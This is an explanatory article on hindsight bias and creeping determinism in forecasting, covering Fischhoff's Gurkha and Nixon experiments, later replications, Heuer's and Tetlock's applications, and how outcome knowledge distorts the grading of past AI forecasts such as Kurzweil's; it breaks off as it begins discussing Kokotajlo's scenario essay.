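# Hindsight bias and creeping determinism in forecasting

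## What is hindsight bias, and how good is the evidence for it?

Hindsight bias, also called the "knew it all along" effect, is people's tendency to judge an outcome as more likely or easier to foresee once they know it happened than they or others judged it beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in his doctoral research at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published in 1975. In their review *Hindsight Bias* (2012), Roese and Vohs counted more than 800 papers on it. The bias matters to forecasting because anyone who grades an old prediction, or asks whether an event was predictable, usually already knows the outcome.

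Roese and Vohs give the example of a voter who, in August 2008, puts Barack Obama's chance of winning the American presidency at 60%. After Obama wins in November, the same voter concludes that the chance in August was at least 80%, even though the evidence available in August has not changed.

That 80% can reflect three different errors. The voter may misremember the forecast ("I said it would happen"), which psychologists call memory distortion. The voter may think that the victory had to happen, given the state of the country, a belief about the world called inevitability. Or the voter may think that he or she personally could have seen it coming, a belief about one's own abilities called foreseeability. One error can occur without another. After a failure at work, for example, people may decide that the project was doomed and also insist that nobody could have known. Roese and Vohs treat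 the three as levels that influence one another, but they acknowledge that the evidence for separating them is sparse.

Hindsight bias is different from learning from an outcome. A doctor who sees a tumour on a new X-ray should use that knowledge to treat the patient. The doctor shows hindsight bias by testifying that a colleague should have spotted the tumour on an earlier X-ray that looks clean to someone who doesn't know about it.

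Outcome bias is a related mistake in which people judge the quality of a past decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Suppose a manager hires someone with solid credentials and the new employee does badly. A superior who now finds "warning signs" in the file and thinks the failure was likely all along shows hindsight bias. It would be outcome bias if the superior granted that nobody could have foreseen the failure but marked the manager down for it anyway. The two often go together, since a decision looks careless once its bad result looks foreseeable.

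### Fischhoff's experiments with the British and the Gurkhas

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a short passage about a war that few of them would know, which began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage contains reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas numbered only some 12,000, but they were brave and the terrain suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to fighting on plains and had trouble finding the enemy in the mountains.

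Students were randomly assigned to five groups. The Before group read only the passage. The four After groups also read a sentence giving the ending, which was different for each group. The British won, so three of these groups read a false ending. All the students then used the passage to estimate the probabilities of four possible outcomes, which had to total 100%. The table shows the average estimates, in per cent, of the English-speaking students who read this passage, 20 in each group.

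| Ending the group read | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate, no peace settlement | Stalemate, peace settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 21.3 | 32.3 | 12.3 |
| British victory | **57.2** | 14.3 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 30.3 | **38.4** | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 25.7 | 17.0 | **48.0** | 9.9 |
| Stalemate, settlement | 33.0 | 15.8 | 24.3 | **27.0** |

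For every outcome, the students who had read that it happened rated it more likely than the other students did, whether or not it had really happened. Fischhoff called this "creeping determinism", the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable. Few students saw the outcome as completely inevitable, as only about 2% of the After students gave the reported outcome a probability of 100%.

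Fischhoff ran the design six times, adding a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two cases from psychotherapy. Across 24 comparisons, the After group's estimate was always higher than the Before group's, significantly so in 22, and the average difference was 10.8 percentage points. The 23.4-point rise for the British victory was the largest, so it is not typical. He printed full figures for only four of the six runs. The shifts in those four average 13.5 points, so the other two, one of them a repeat of the Gurkha passage with Hebrew-speaking students, must have averaged little more than 5.

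Being told an outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds, meaning the probability *p* divided by 1 − *p*. People often say mistakenly that the probability itself doubled, and Fischhoff's own statement that a report "approximately doubles its perceived likelihood" can be read that way. For a British victory, the odds rose from 0.338/0.662, or 0.51, to 0.572/0.428, or 1.34, a factor of 2.6. Across the 24 comparisons, the factor ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 and averaged 1.96. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 50% to 67%, not 100%. Since each Before group's four probabilities add up to 100%, they average 25%, so a typical rise of 10.8 points ends at about 36%. Doubling the odds comes closest to doubling the probability when an outcome is unlikely, and unlikely outcomes also had the largest increases in odds. For example, one ending of the Atlanta story rose from 11.2% to 30.6%.

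The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each statement in the passage had mattered to the result, and these ratings too varied with the ending they read. The statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 4.28 among students who had no ending, 5.78 among those who read of a British victory and 4.11 among those who read of a Gurkha one. The remark that the campaign was not glorious scored 4.50 with no ending and 5.89 with a Gurkha victory, but hardly differed from the no-ending score with a British one. This may be the more troubling finding for anyone who reviews a forecast after the event, because knowing the outcome affected how students judged the evidence as well as the probabilities they gave. Fischhoff cites a similar observation by Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of Pearl Harbor, that a signal is always clear once the disaster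 it pointed to has happened.

None of this yet proves an error, because learning an outcome can justify changing an estimate. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. After two draws of each colour, blue has a 50% chance on the fifth draw. If the fifth ball is blue, a sensible observer should raise their estimate for blue above 50%, because the draw is evidence about the mixture. Similarly, a student who reads that the Gurkhas won may have learned something about mountain warfare.

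Fischhoff's other two experiments rule out most of that defence by asking questions whose answers could be checked. In Experiment 2, 80 students read the passages with an ending and had to answer as they would have without knowing it. If they could set the ending aside, their answers should have matched the Before group's, but they rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher on average, not significantly less than the original 10.8. In Experiment 3, another 94 students had to guess how students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not.

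Some of the evidence is weak. Experiment 2 reused the Before groups from Experiment 1 instead of recruiting new ones. It also found almost no effect for the famous passage. Students put the probability of a British victory at 29.8%, against 29.4% in the Before group, and for two of the other three endings the difference ran opposite to hindsight bias. Fischhoff saw no reason for this other than sampling error, which is plausible with 15 to 20 people in a group. In Experiment 3, the estimate for a British victory rose from 26.4% to 39.4%.

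### Remembering forecasts of Nixon's trips

Asking people what they would have predicted yields only a hypothetical judgement, so Fischhoff and Beyth studied forecasts that people had actually made. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and then the Soviet Union, students in Jerusalem and Beersheba estimated the probability of each of fifteen possible results of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. Later, without warning, the researchers asked them to recall those probabilities, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then marked which events they believed had happened. Some 119 of them completed both rounds.

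Of the students who answered after about two weeks, 67% mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. After three to six months, the share was 84%. Chance alone would give about 50%. The difference between 67% and 84% falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 84% counts one class of 41 students twice because it answered about both trips. The percentages also don't measure how far the students' memories moved.

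Fischhoff and Beyth also estimated how far memories shifted by fitting a line to the typical remembered probabilities for events that students believed had happened: remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability. By that line, a student who had said 20% would remember saying about 61%, and one who had said 80% would remember about 84%. Some of the points behind the line rest on five answers or fewer, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. Still, it is clear enough that students' memories changed most for the forecasts that had been most wrong.

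Only 57% of students showed the bias for events they believed had *not* happened, and after the longer gap the figure was 51%, about what chance would produce. Fischhoff and Beyth had not expected this. They suggest that a non-event makes less of an impression, and that Nixon's trips were in any case better known for what failed to happen.

Hindsight bias does practical harm by making people forget how often they were surprised. Students later believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had occurred. Yet among the events they remembered rating below 30%, they believed hardly any had occurred. A forecaster who relies on such a memory finds little to correct. Making an explicit forecast did not seem to protect students, since those who had never made one and only reconstructed what they would have said showed much the same bias.

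### Why knowing the outcome changes the judgement

Fischhoff's preferred explanation is assimilation. People who learn how a story ends immediately work the ending into what they already know and adjust the rest until the whole makes sense. The relevance ratings suggest that they give more weight to facts that fit the ending and less to those that don't. Because this takes so little effort, people don't notice doing it, and they have no unaltered memory of their earlier view to return to. That would explain why people in Experiments 2 and 3 could not ignore the ending when they tried.

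Anchoring is a second possible explanation. People estimating an unknown quantity often start from a salient value and adjust, usually too little. Someone who knows the outcome may start from 100%, or from how likely the outcome seems now, and try to work back to how likely it seemed before. Suppose the original forecast was 30% and the event now looks 70% likely. Someone who starts at 70% and adjusts too little will arrive at a number in between, perhaps 50%, which will feel like a memory of the original forecast.

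Hindsight bias may also arise because alternatives are hard to imagine. A person who knows the outcome tends to reason backwards from it. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where one could have got lost on the way in. Later experiments, which Roese and Vohs review, give this idea some direct support. People who had to list ten ways things could have gone differently showed *more* hindsight bias than people who had to list two. Ten are hard to think of, and the participants seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the actual result was bound to happen. When the experimenters led them to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room, the effect disappeared.

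Motives also affect hindsight bias, but less predictably. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 Israeli election, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. Yet several studies have found less bias after bad outcomes than after good ones. To reconcile these results, Roese and Vohs suggest that people who feel responsible for a failure protect themselves by saying nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders lose nothing by claiming they did.

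Blank, Musch and Pohl, in their overview *Hindsight Bias* (2007), conclude that no single theory explains all of hindsight bias. People seem to misremember their forecasts mainly because of memory processes, and to see events as inevitable mainly because they construct causal stories about them. The overview also describes a more charitable view, that the bias is a by-product of useful learning, because people who replace old estimates with better ones have trouble recalling the old ones. Blank, Musch and Pohl found surprisingly little research that tested this link between learning and the bias.

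### Replications and the size of the effect

Fischhoff's groups were small by today's standards, so it matters whether others can replicate his results. Replication studies usually report the size of an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals' answers spread. If the standard deviation is 20 points, a *d* of 0.60 is a gap of 12 points. When answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.60 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 73% of those who don't. With a *d* of 0.12, that figure is 55%, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected if there were no effect.

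The atlas of replications kept by the open-science network FORRT lists three replications of Fischhoff (1975), one successful and two failed. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) reports the successful one, a close replication of Experiment 2 with 890 people that found an average *d* of 0.60. The paper also reports a *d* of 0.40 among another 608 people, but that study repeated an experiment on how people judge scientific results after reading them, from *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977). It therefore supports the existence of hindsight bias but provides no further evidence on the Gurkha passage or the other 1975 vignettes.

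Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in a preprint also titled *Hindsight Bias*, failed to replicate the effect. They too repeated Experiment 2, in a preregistered study of 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference between judgements made with and without the outcome, and a pooled *d* of only 0.12. Those figures come from the first version of the preprint; the team has since posted a third. The other failed replication in the atlas, a 2024 study by Pinto, may well describe the same project, since it also looks at depressive symptoms and states its null result in almost the same words. If so, there is one failed replication to set against the one success, rather than two.

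If the 431 people in the Brazilian study were spread evenly over five groups, as in Fischhoff's original design, a single comparison would detect a true *d* of 0.60 almost every time and a *d* of 0.40 roughly seven times in ten. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with an effect as large as Chen and colleagues found, and fits better with a modest one that varies between populations and materials. An earlier study across four continents found such variation, with the bias appearing in every group except the Germans and the Dutch, according to *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias* (Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, 2012), which suggests that those participants may have known the material better.

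Two meta-analyses also found a modest effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 and found a *d* of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. These results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35 when groups are equal in size. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also estimated how many people might decide something differently because of the bias. The minimum was zero, and the maximum was between 7% and 27%, depending on the task and the kind of outcome.

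Even 0.39 may be too high for forecasting. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects in studies that used almanac questions (such as the height of a tower) than in studies of real events or case histories, and forecasters deal with real events. The estimate may also be inflated because 83 of the 95 studies were published, and journals have tended to prefer positive results. However, the averages don't easily explain the Brazilian failure, because neutral outcomes, like those Seda and colleagues used, were associated with larger effects than good or bad ones.

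The bias is hard to dismiss as an artefact of one set of vignettes because it also appears in tasks that have almost nothing in common with them. Wu and colleagues had 97 people judge whether blurred photographs contained a person. Other participants, who had first seen the sharp versions, estimated how many of the 97 had said yes, and their estimates were skewed towards the answer they knew (average *d* = 0.52). The researchers found that the pattern in these data closely matched the pattern in remembered forecasts of Nixon's trips (R² = 0.87, where 1 is a perfect fit).

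In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff lists medical diagnosis, patent evaluation, court cases and safety engineering among the fields where researchers have implicated the bias in practical problems. He writes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct what they used to think might reduce it.

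## What does it do to forecasters, and what did Tetlock advise?

In 1978, three years after Fischhoff's paper, CIA officer Richards Heuer applied its findings to intelligence analysts in an article for the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. The CIA (1999) reissued the article as a chapter of his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Heuer wanted to explain why analysts and their critics disagree so much about the quality of past estimates. He thought that self-interest was part of the reason, but that both sides also know the outcome when they judge, and that this knowledge misleads them differently depending on their role.

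### The analyst, the consumer and the overseer

Analysts remember their past estimates as closer to the truth than they were, as Fischhoff and Beyth's students did with their predictions about Nixon's trips.

Consumers, the officials who read intelligence reports, tend to underestimate how much they learn from them. Heuer's evidence is another of Fischhoff's experiments, in which some 320 people answered 75 factual questions from almanacs and encyclopedias and gave the probability that each answer was right. One group then received 25 new questions of similar difficulty with the correct answers marked, and had to respond as if they had not seen the answers. They gave the correct answer a higher probability than they plausibly could have unaided on 19 of the 25 questions in one run and 20 in another.

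Overseers who investigate intelligence failures, for example on behalf of Congress, must decide whether analysts could have foreseen an event from the information available at the time. Like the students who knew how the Gurkha war ended, they make this judgment already knowing the outcome. Heuer concludes that they will blame analysts more than the facts warrant. After a coup, an analyst may therefore believe that their report more or less predicted it, while a reader remembers learning nothing from the report and a committee finds that the analyst missed the obvious.

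The evidence that this happens inside intelligence agencies was thin. Fischhoff's participants were students, so Heuer ran a small test on several analysts who had made numerical estimates on two subjects. He said the conditions were poor and the results were not clear-cut. He still concluded that intelligence staff have all three biases, and expected theirs to be stronger than the students' because their careers depend on being right. His conclusion goes well beyond his test, which covered only analysts' memories, not the judgements of consumers or overseers. He had trouble finding more cases because CIA estimates rarely included numerical probabilities, and often nobody could clearly determine whether the predicted event had happened.

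Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, brought the warning to a different audience in his 2007 essay *Hindsight bias*. He credits the Gurkha experiment to Fischhoff and Beyth, but their paper is about Nixon's trips. One reader searched it for "Gurkha" and found nothing, and another pointed to Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* instead. Yudkowsky also writes that people who know the answer "vastly" overestimate how predictable it was, which is too strong for an average shift of about 11 percentage points.

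The essay is more useful on what overseers leave out. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the O-rings, the seals that failed in the cold, had shown signs of trouble. Yudkowsky argues that preventing the disaster would have meant acting on every warning that looked equally serious at the time, which would have cost far more than fixing the O-rings. One commenter objected that hindsight is sometimes right, and that before the attacks of 11 September 2001 some officials had apparently worried about something much like them. Another asked which fifty other things those officials had been worried about. An investigator with access to the files could count how many warnings that had looked equally serious came to nothing.

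### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock came to forecasting through a similar puzzle. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that nobody expected Mikhail Gorbachev to reform the Soviet Union as radically as he did. Afterwards, almost everyone felt they had been right in some way. Conservatives said American pressure had forced the change, and liberals said the failing Soviet economy would have brought it about anyway.

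In 1988 Tetlock asked experts how likely the Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power in the Soviet Union within five years. In 1992–93, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, he reminded them of the question and asked them to recall their answers. The probabilities they recalled were on average 31 percentage points higher than those they had given, and one expert who had said 20% remembered saying 70%. Tetlock describes this in *Superforecasting* (2015), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, and the Slate Star Codex post *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"* reproduces the passage.

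That is almost three times the average shift in Fischhoff's vignettes, but some of it may be ordinary forgetting over the four or five years since the forecasts. Someone who gave a low number has more room to err upwards than downwards. An expert who had said 10%, forgot it completely and then picked a number at random would be 40 points too high on average. To isolate hindsight bias, we would also need to know how experts remembered their forecasts for an equally unlikely event that did *not* happen. Even so, it is hard to see how forgetting alone would take someone from 20% to 70%.

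Tetlock's much larger study of experts, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists hindsight bias among the effects the study confirmed outside the laboratory. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been and other people's as less accurate.

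Tetlock observed that hindsight bias makes it hard to convince people they were wrong, because they remember being right. The bias was weaker among the experts he called foxes than among those he called hedgehogs. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big idea, whereas foxes draw on many smaller ones and are more willing to doubt themselves. Foxes also forecast better. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that one hedgehog defended hindsight bias as a useful way of uncluttering the mind.

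Experts who did remember their forecasts correctly found other ways to avoid concluding that they had been wrong. They said the predicted event had almost happened (the "close call" defence) or would still happen later ("off on timing"). Either can be true, since a sensible 70% forecast fails three times in ten. But Collins notes that hardly any experts made the close-call excuse for rivals whose predictions had failed. When Tetlock gave forecasters partial credit for near misses, the hedgehogs caught up with the foxes only if the credit was implausibly large.

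Tetlock measured the effect on experts' confidence by comparing how far they changed their minds after each result with the change prescribed by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. When their forecasts came true, hedgehogs made 80% of the prescribed change and foxes 60%. When their forecasts failed, foxes still made 59% of it, but hedgehogs made only 19%, and some became *more* confident in their original view. If the theorem calls for a ten-point rise in confidence after a success and a ten-point fall after a failure, one of each should leave confidence unchanged. A fox would end up almost back at the start, while a hedgehog would be about six points more confident.

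LeCompte reports that hedgehogs tended to see the distant past as inevitable, but the recent past, in which they had made their own forecasts, as full of accidents.

### The eighth commandment

*Superforecasting* ends with an appendix of advice, *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015). In the heading of the eighth commandment, Tetlock and Gardner advise forecasters to look for the errors behind their mistakes "but beware of rearview-mirror hindsight biases". They don't mention hindsight in the eight sentences under the heading. They say more about it in the first commandment, on choosing which questions to attempt. There they suggest that anyone who thinks they could have predicted in 1940 that Dwight Eisenhower, then an unknown colonel, would win the 1952 presidential election may have one of the worst cases of hindsight bias on record.

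In the text of the eighth commandment, Tetlock and Gardner advise forecasters to own their failures and hold post-mortems to find exactly where they went wrong. They think the more common error is to learn too little and overlook a flaw in one's basic assumptions. But a forecaster can also learn too much, by abandoning a basically sound approach that failed because of a small technical mistake with large consequences. They recommend post-mortems of successes too, because a forecaster may have been right only because two errors cancelled out, and will eventually get a nasty surprise if they keep reasoning the same way.

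Although Tetlock and Gardner don't say so explicitly, hindsight bias can cause each of these problems. People who remember a failed forecast as nearly right will see little to fix. If they decide instead that the result was obvious all along, they may throw out a method that was merely unlucky. And a success that looks inevitable afterwards hardly seems worth reviewing.

The eighth commandment gives forecasters no way to tell whether they are learning too little or too much. A reader on the forum where a user transcribed the appendix complained that most of the commandments recommend a balance between two extremes without enough detail to find it. For the eighth, a little arithmetic helps to find that balance.

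### Learning from an outcome without changing the record

Suppose a forecaster has two models of what causes an event. Model A gives the event a 20% chance and model B gives it 60%. The forecaster puts 70% trust in A and 30% in B, so the forecast is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 60% = 32%. The event then happens. The Brier score is (1 − 0.32)² = 0.46, which is worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

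The forecaster should now trust model B more, because it gave the event a higher chance. B contributed 18 points of the original 32% forecast, so trust in B rises to 18/32, or 56%. The forecast for a similar event becomes 0.44 × 20% + 0.56 × 60%, or about 42.5%. The table also shows how the forecaster should have updated if the event had not happened.

| | Before | After the event happens | If it had not happened |
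|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in model A | 70% | 44% | 82% |
| Trust in model B | 30% | 56% | 18% |
| Forecast for a similar event | 32% | 42.5% | 27% |

A forecaster who moves from 32% to 42.5% is learning, but would show hindsight bias by remembering the first forecast as 42.5%. Using that false memory, the forecaster would calculate a better Brier score, 0.33 instead of 0.46, and so feel less need to change anything.

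Hindsight bias could also make forecasters change their forecasts too much. A forecaster who believes they trusted B at 56% all along, and then updates on the event, counts the same evidence twice. Their trust in B rises to 79% and their next forecast to 52%. A forecaster who decides B was obviously right from the start would forecast 60%. One who dismisses the event as bad luck stays at 32% and learns nothing from it.

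The calculation assumes that one of the two models is right and that the new event is similar. In practice, both models may be wrong, and reweighting them can't reveal that. Forecasters also rarely have such exact numbers. Still, the example shows that one surprising result usually justifies a moderate change, and that calculating its size requires knowing how much the forecaster originally trusted each model, as well as the original forecast.

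### Do the remedies work?

Warnings about hindsight bias do very little by themselves. Heuer describes a group of experimental subjects who were told about the bias and the earlier results, tried to compensate, and failed. Yudkowsky cites an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), based on a real lawsuit over a flood caused by a blocked drawbridge. Participants judged whether the city had been negligent in not hiring someone to watch the bridge, and were told to find negligence if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. Of those who did not know about the flood, 76% thought it too unlikely to require precautions. Of those who did know, 57% found the city negligent. Another group knew about the flood and was also told to avoid hindsight bias, and 56% of them found negligence.

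Making people explain how things could have turned out differently has better support. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Hal Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some learned which diagnosis was correct, then estimated the probabilities they would have given without knowing. Those who first had to write one reason for each diagnosis showed the bias less often than those who did not. This probably helps because it makes people recall the evidence for the alternatives.

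Heuer's own remedy follows the same idea. He suggests a question for each role:

- **Analyst:** If the opposite had happened, would I have been surprised?
- **Consumer:** If this report had told me the opposite, would I have believed it?
- **Overseer:** If the opposite had happened, would it have been predictable from the information available then?

The forecaster who said 32% should answer the analyst's question with a clear no, because the forecast gave the opposite result a 68% chance. If the forecaster now thinks the opposite result would have been astonishing, the outcome has probably affected their memory.

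The consumer's question resembles a trick that the physician Archie Cochrane played on a group of cardiologists, as retold by Tetlock and Gardner. The cardiologists had opposed his trial comparing hospital cardiac units with home care. Cochrane told them that the early results slightly favoured the cardiac units, though not significantly, and they demanded that he stop the trial at once as unethical. When he revealed that he had swapped the results and home care was slightly ahead, nobody spoke. Cochrane had to deceive them to get an honest answer, which suggests that people who ask themselves such a question may not answer it honestly.

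Heuer claims only that his questions "may help" and reports no test of them. The experiment by Arkes and colleagues is encouraging, but its participants had to write down reasons, whereas anyone can answer Heuer's questions with a quick yes or no.

Listing ten alternatives produced more hindsight bias than listing two in the experiments described earlier, so more alternatives are not always better. Tetlock found a related problem when he asked experts to divide possible futures into detailed scenarios. Their probabilities for whether Quebec would leave Canada added up to 100%, as they should. But according to Collins, their probabilities for the detailed scenarios added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among foxes. Even after the foxes scaled their numbers back to 100%, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

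Tetlock also tried scenario exercises about the past. LeCompte reports that when experts worked through the conditions that had actually existed, they remembered their forecasts more accurately, though still not perfectly. When they imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to far more than 100%. A reviewer therefore probably does best to write out one or two plausible alternatives, based on evidence available at the time, and check that the probabilities still total 100%.

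Forecasters who keep written records don't have to rely on memory. Making an explicit forecast did not protect Fischhoff and Beyth's students from hindsight bias, so forecasters need to look up what they predicted. The prediction also has to be a number, because a vague phrase can let someone remember being right whatever happens. In 1951 American intelligence reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who was responsible for the report, had meant odds of about 65 to 35. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

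Scoring also makes excuses harder to sustain. Tetlock and colleagues argue that the close-call and off-on-timing defences are easier to use when predictions are vague, and that a forecaster who keeps losing in a public tournament comes under growing pressure to reconsider. The argument is reasonable, but they did not test whether tournaments reduce hindsight bias. Nor does a score show whether an event was foreseeable. The forecaster in the example can look up the 32% and still insist that anyone sensible would have trusted model B. A record of the reasons, including the 70% trust in A and why it seemed right, would make that claim harder to maintain.

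The best-known evidence for Tetlock's advice as a whole comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team he co-led in a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011. The project randomly assigned some forecasters to about an hour of training, and they were roughly 10% more accurate than those who didn't get it. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, describes the commandments as behaviours "experimentally demonstrated" to boost accuracy. But the experiment tested the training as a whole, which also covered base rates, averaging several estimates and updating on new evidence, so it cannot show how much of the gain, if any, came from post-mortems.

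The project did collect some data on the separate parts. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick which of ten principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Those who cited comparison classes, meaning how often similar things had happened before, tended to be more accurate, and those who cited post-mortems tended to be less accurate. People usually hold post-mortems after a forecast has gone badly, so this doesn't mean that post-mortems do harm. To find out whether they help, researchers would have to randomly assign forecasters to do them or not and compare the two groups' later forecasts.

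## How does knowing the outcome distort the grading of old AI forecasts?

Nobody appears to have measured hindsight bias about AI forecasts directly. A direct test would repeat Fischhoff and Beyth's study of Nixon's trips, using forecasts of AI milestones instead. Forecasts for such a test already exist, since *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares those that some machine-learning researchers made in 2016 and 2019. For now, the claim that hindsight distorts the grading of AI forecasts rests on general research on hindsight bias and on individual cases.

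Graders need to know what happened to say whether a prediction came true, but that knowledge can distort their other judgements. When they decide what a vague sentence meant, they may be tempted to choose the meaning that fits events. When they choose which sentences count as predictions, they may forget the misses, as Fischhoff and Beyth's students forgot how often they had been surprised. They may also take one striking hit as proof of skill. If 100 people each publish a scenario with an independent 5% chance of coming roughly true, the chance that at least one of them will seem to have foreseen events is over 99%.

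The choice of which forecasts to grade can by itself determine whether AI progress looks overhyped or underestimated. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers only the "loudest" public predictions about AI, and by August 2026 one of the five settled ones had come true, which suggests hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself, and found that almost everyone had expected progress to be slower than it was.

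A forecaster's self-interest or ambiguous wording can distort grades in the same way as hindsight bias. Comparing different people's grades helps distinguish these causes. If self-interest is the cause, outsiders should give lower grades than the forecaster does. If the wording is ambiguous, outsiders should also disagree among themselves. Hindsight bias is harder to detect this way because the outsiders have it too. Measuring it would require graders who don't know the outcome, and few people can now read a 2021 essay about chatbots without knowing what happened next.

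### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil described what life would be like in 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for that year and graded 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The science journalist John Rennie reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) that Kurzweil had counted only 108 predictions in the same book earlier in 2010.

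For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong recruited outsiders because he didn't trust any single judge, including himself. Nine volunteers rated a list of 172 predictions on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group did the same through Youtopia, a website where volunteers collected points. In 2020, Armstrong had 34 raters repeat the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019.

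| Graders | Year predicted | Number of predictions | Right or nearly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | about 24% | about 65% |

Kurzweil objects that his critics cherry-pick. One of them, he writes, listed five false predictions and three accurate ones and ignored nearly all the rest. He also thinks a prediction that comes true a year or two after 2009 should count, because he made his predictions by decade and his opponents usually say that a technology is decades or centuries away. He has a bet with the computing pioneer Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass as human.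 Kurzweil argues that if one passed in 2033, he would lose the bet but would still have been right about the future.

This is a reasonable way to compare two views of the future but a poor way to grade a date. Rennie points out that Kurzweil took up forecasting because he thought most inventions fail through bad timing. Anyone who had planned a product around his dates could have been in trouble. Lateness explains little of the gap between his grades and the volunteers', since his score is still 78% without the 12 "essentially correct" predictions.

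The wording of a forecast probably matters more. Kurzweil says three-dimensional chips were in common use in 2009, because makers of image sensors and some other components stacked their circuits. Yet he cites a forecast that the main stacking technology he discusses would have 6% of the chip market by 2015. When a critic objected that hardly anyone had a display that projects images onto the eye, Kurzweil answered that he had never said such displays would be common. Rennie complains that Kurzweil rejects literal readings of his forecasts when they hurt him and relies on exact wording when it helps.

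These results don't isolate hindsight bias. Armstrong's volunteers and Kurzweil all knew how 2009 had turned out, so the difference between 86% and 42% probably comes more from self-interest and ambiguity than from hindsight. The two groups of volunteers had no obvious stake in the result, yet their scores still differed by 12 points. One commenter suggested that some volunteers may also have marked predictions false because they hadn't heard of the latest products.

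Hindsight bias is easier to see in judgements of how hard a prediction was. Kurzweil wrote that drivers would be using intelligent roads for long journeys, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list counted this as two predictions, and one rater marked the first false and the second true. The rater thought the second was trivial, then wondered whether that was hindsight bias. Kurzweil's best-scoring prediction for 2019 was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong argues that this was far from certain in 1999, when many people expected utopian changes, even though it seems obvious now.

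A prediction can also look more impressive than it was. In 2005 Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" by 2010. He seems to have been right if "disappear" means moving into pockets and clothes, as computers did with smartphones. But Rennie notes that smartphones were already on sale in 2005, so on that reading the prediction had already come true when Kurzweil made it.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". He argued that even 30% is much better than chance for claims this specific. But he admitted he had no decent way to calculate what chance would be, so the scores don't show how much skill Kurzweil had.

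For the later exercise, Armstrong told his raters to judge the predictions against the world of 2019, not the world when they answered. The instruction mattered because by spring 2020 the pandemic had moved most teaching and meetings online, which made two predictions that had been false in 2019 look true.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The essay tells a story about each year from 2022 to 2026. He meant it as his best guess at a plausible future and did not expect every detail to come true.

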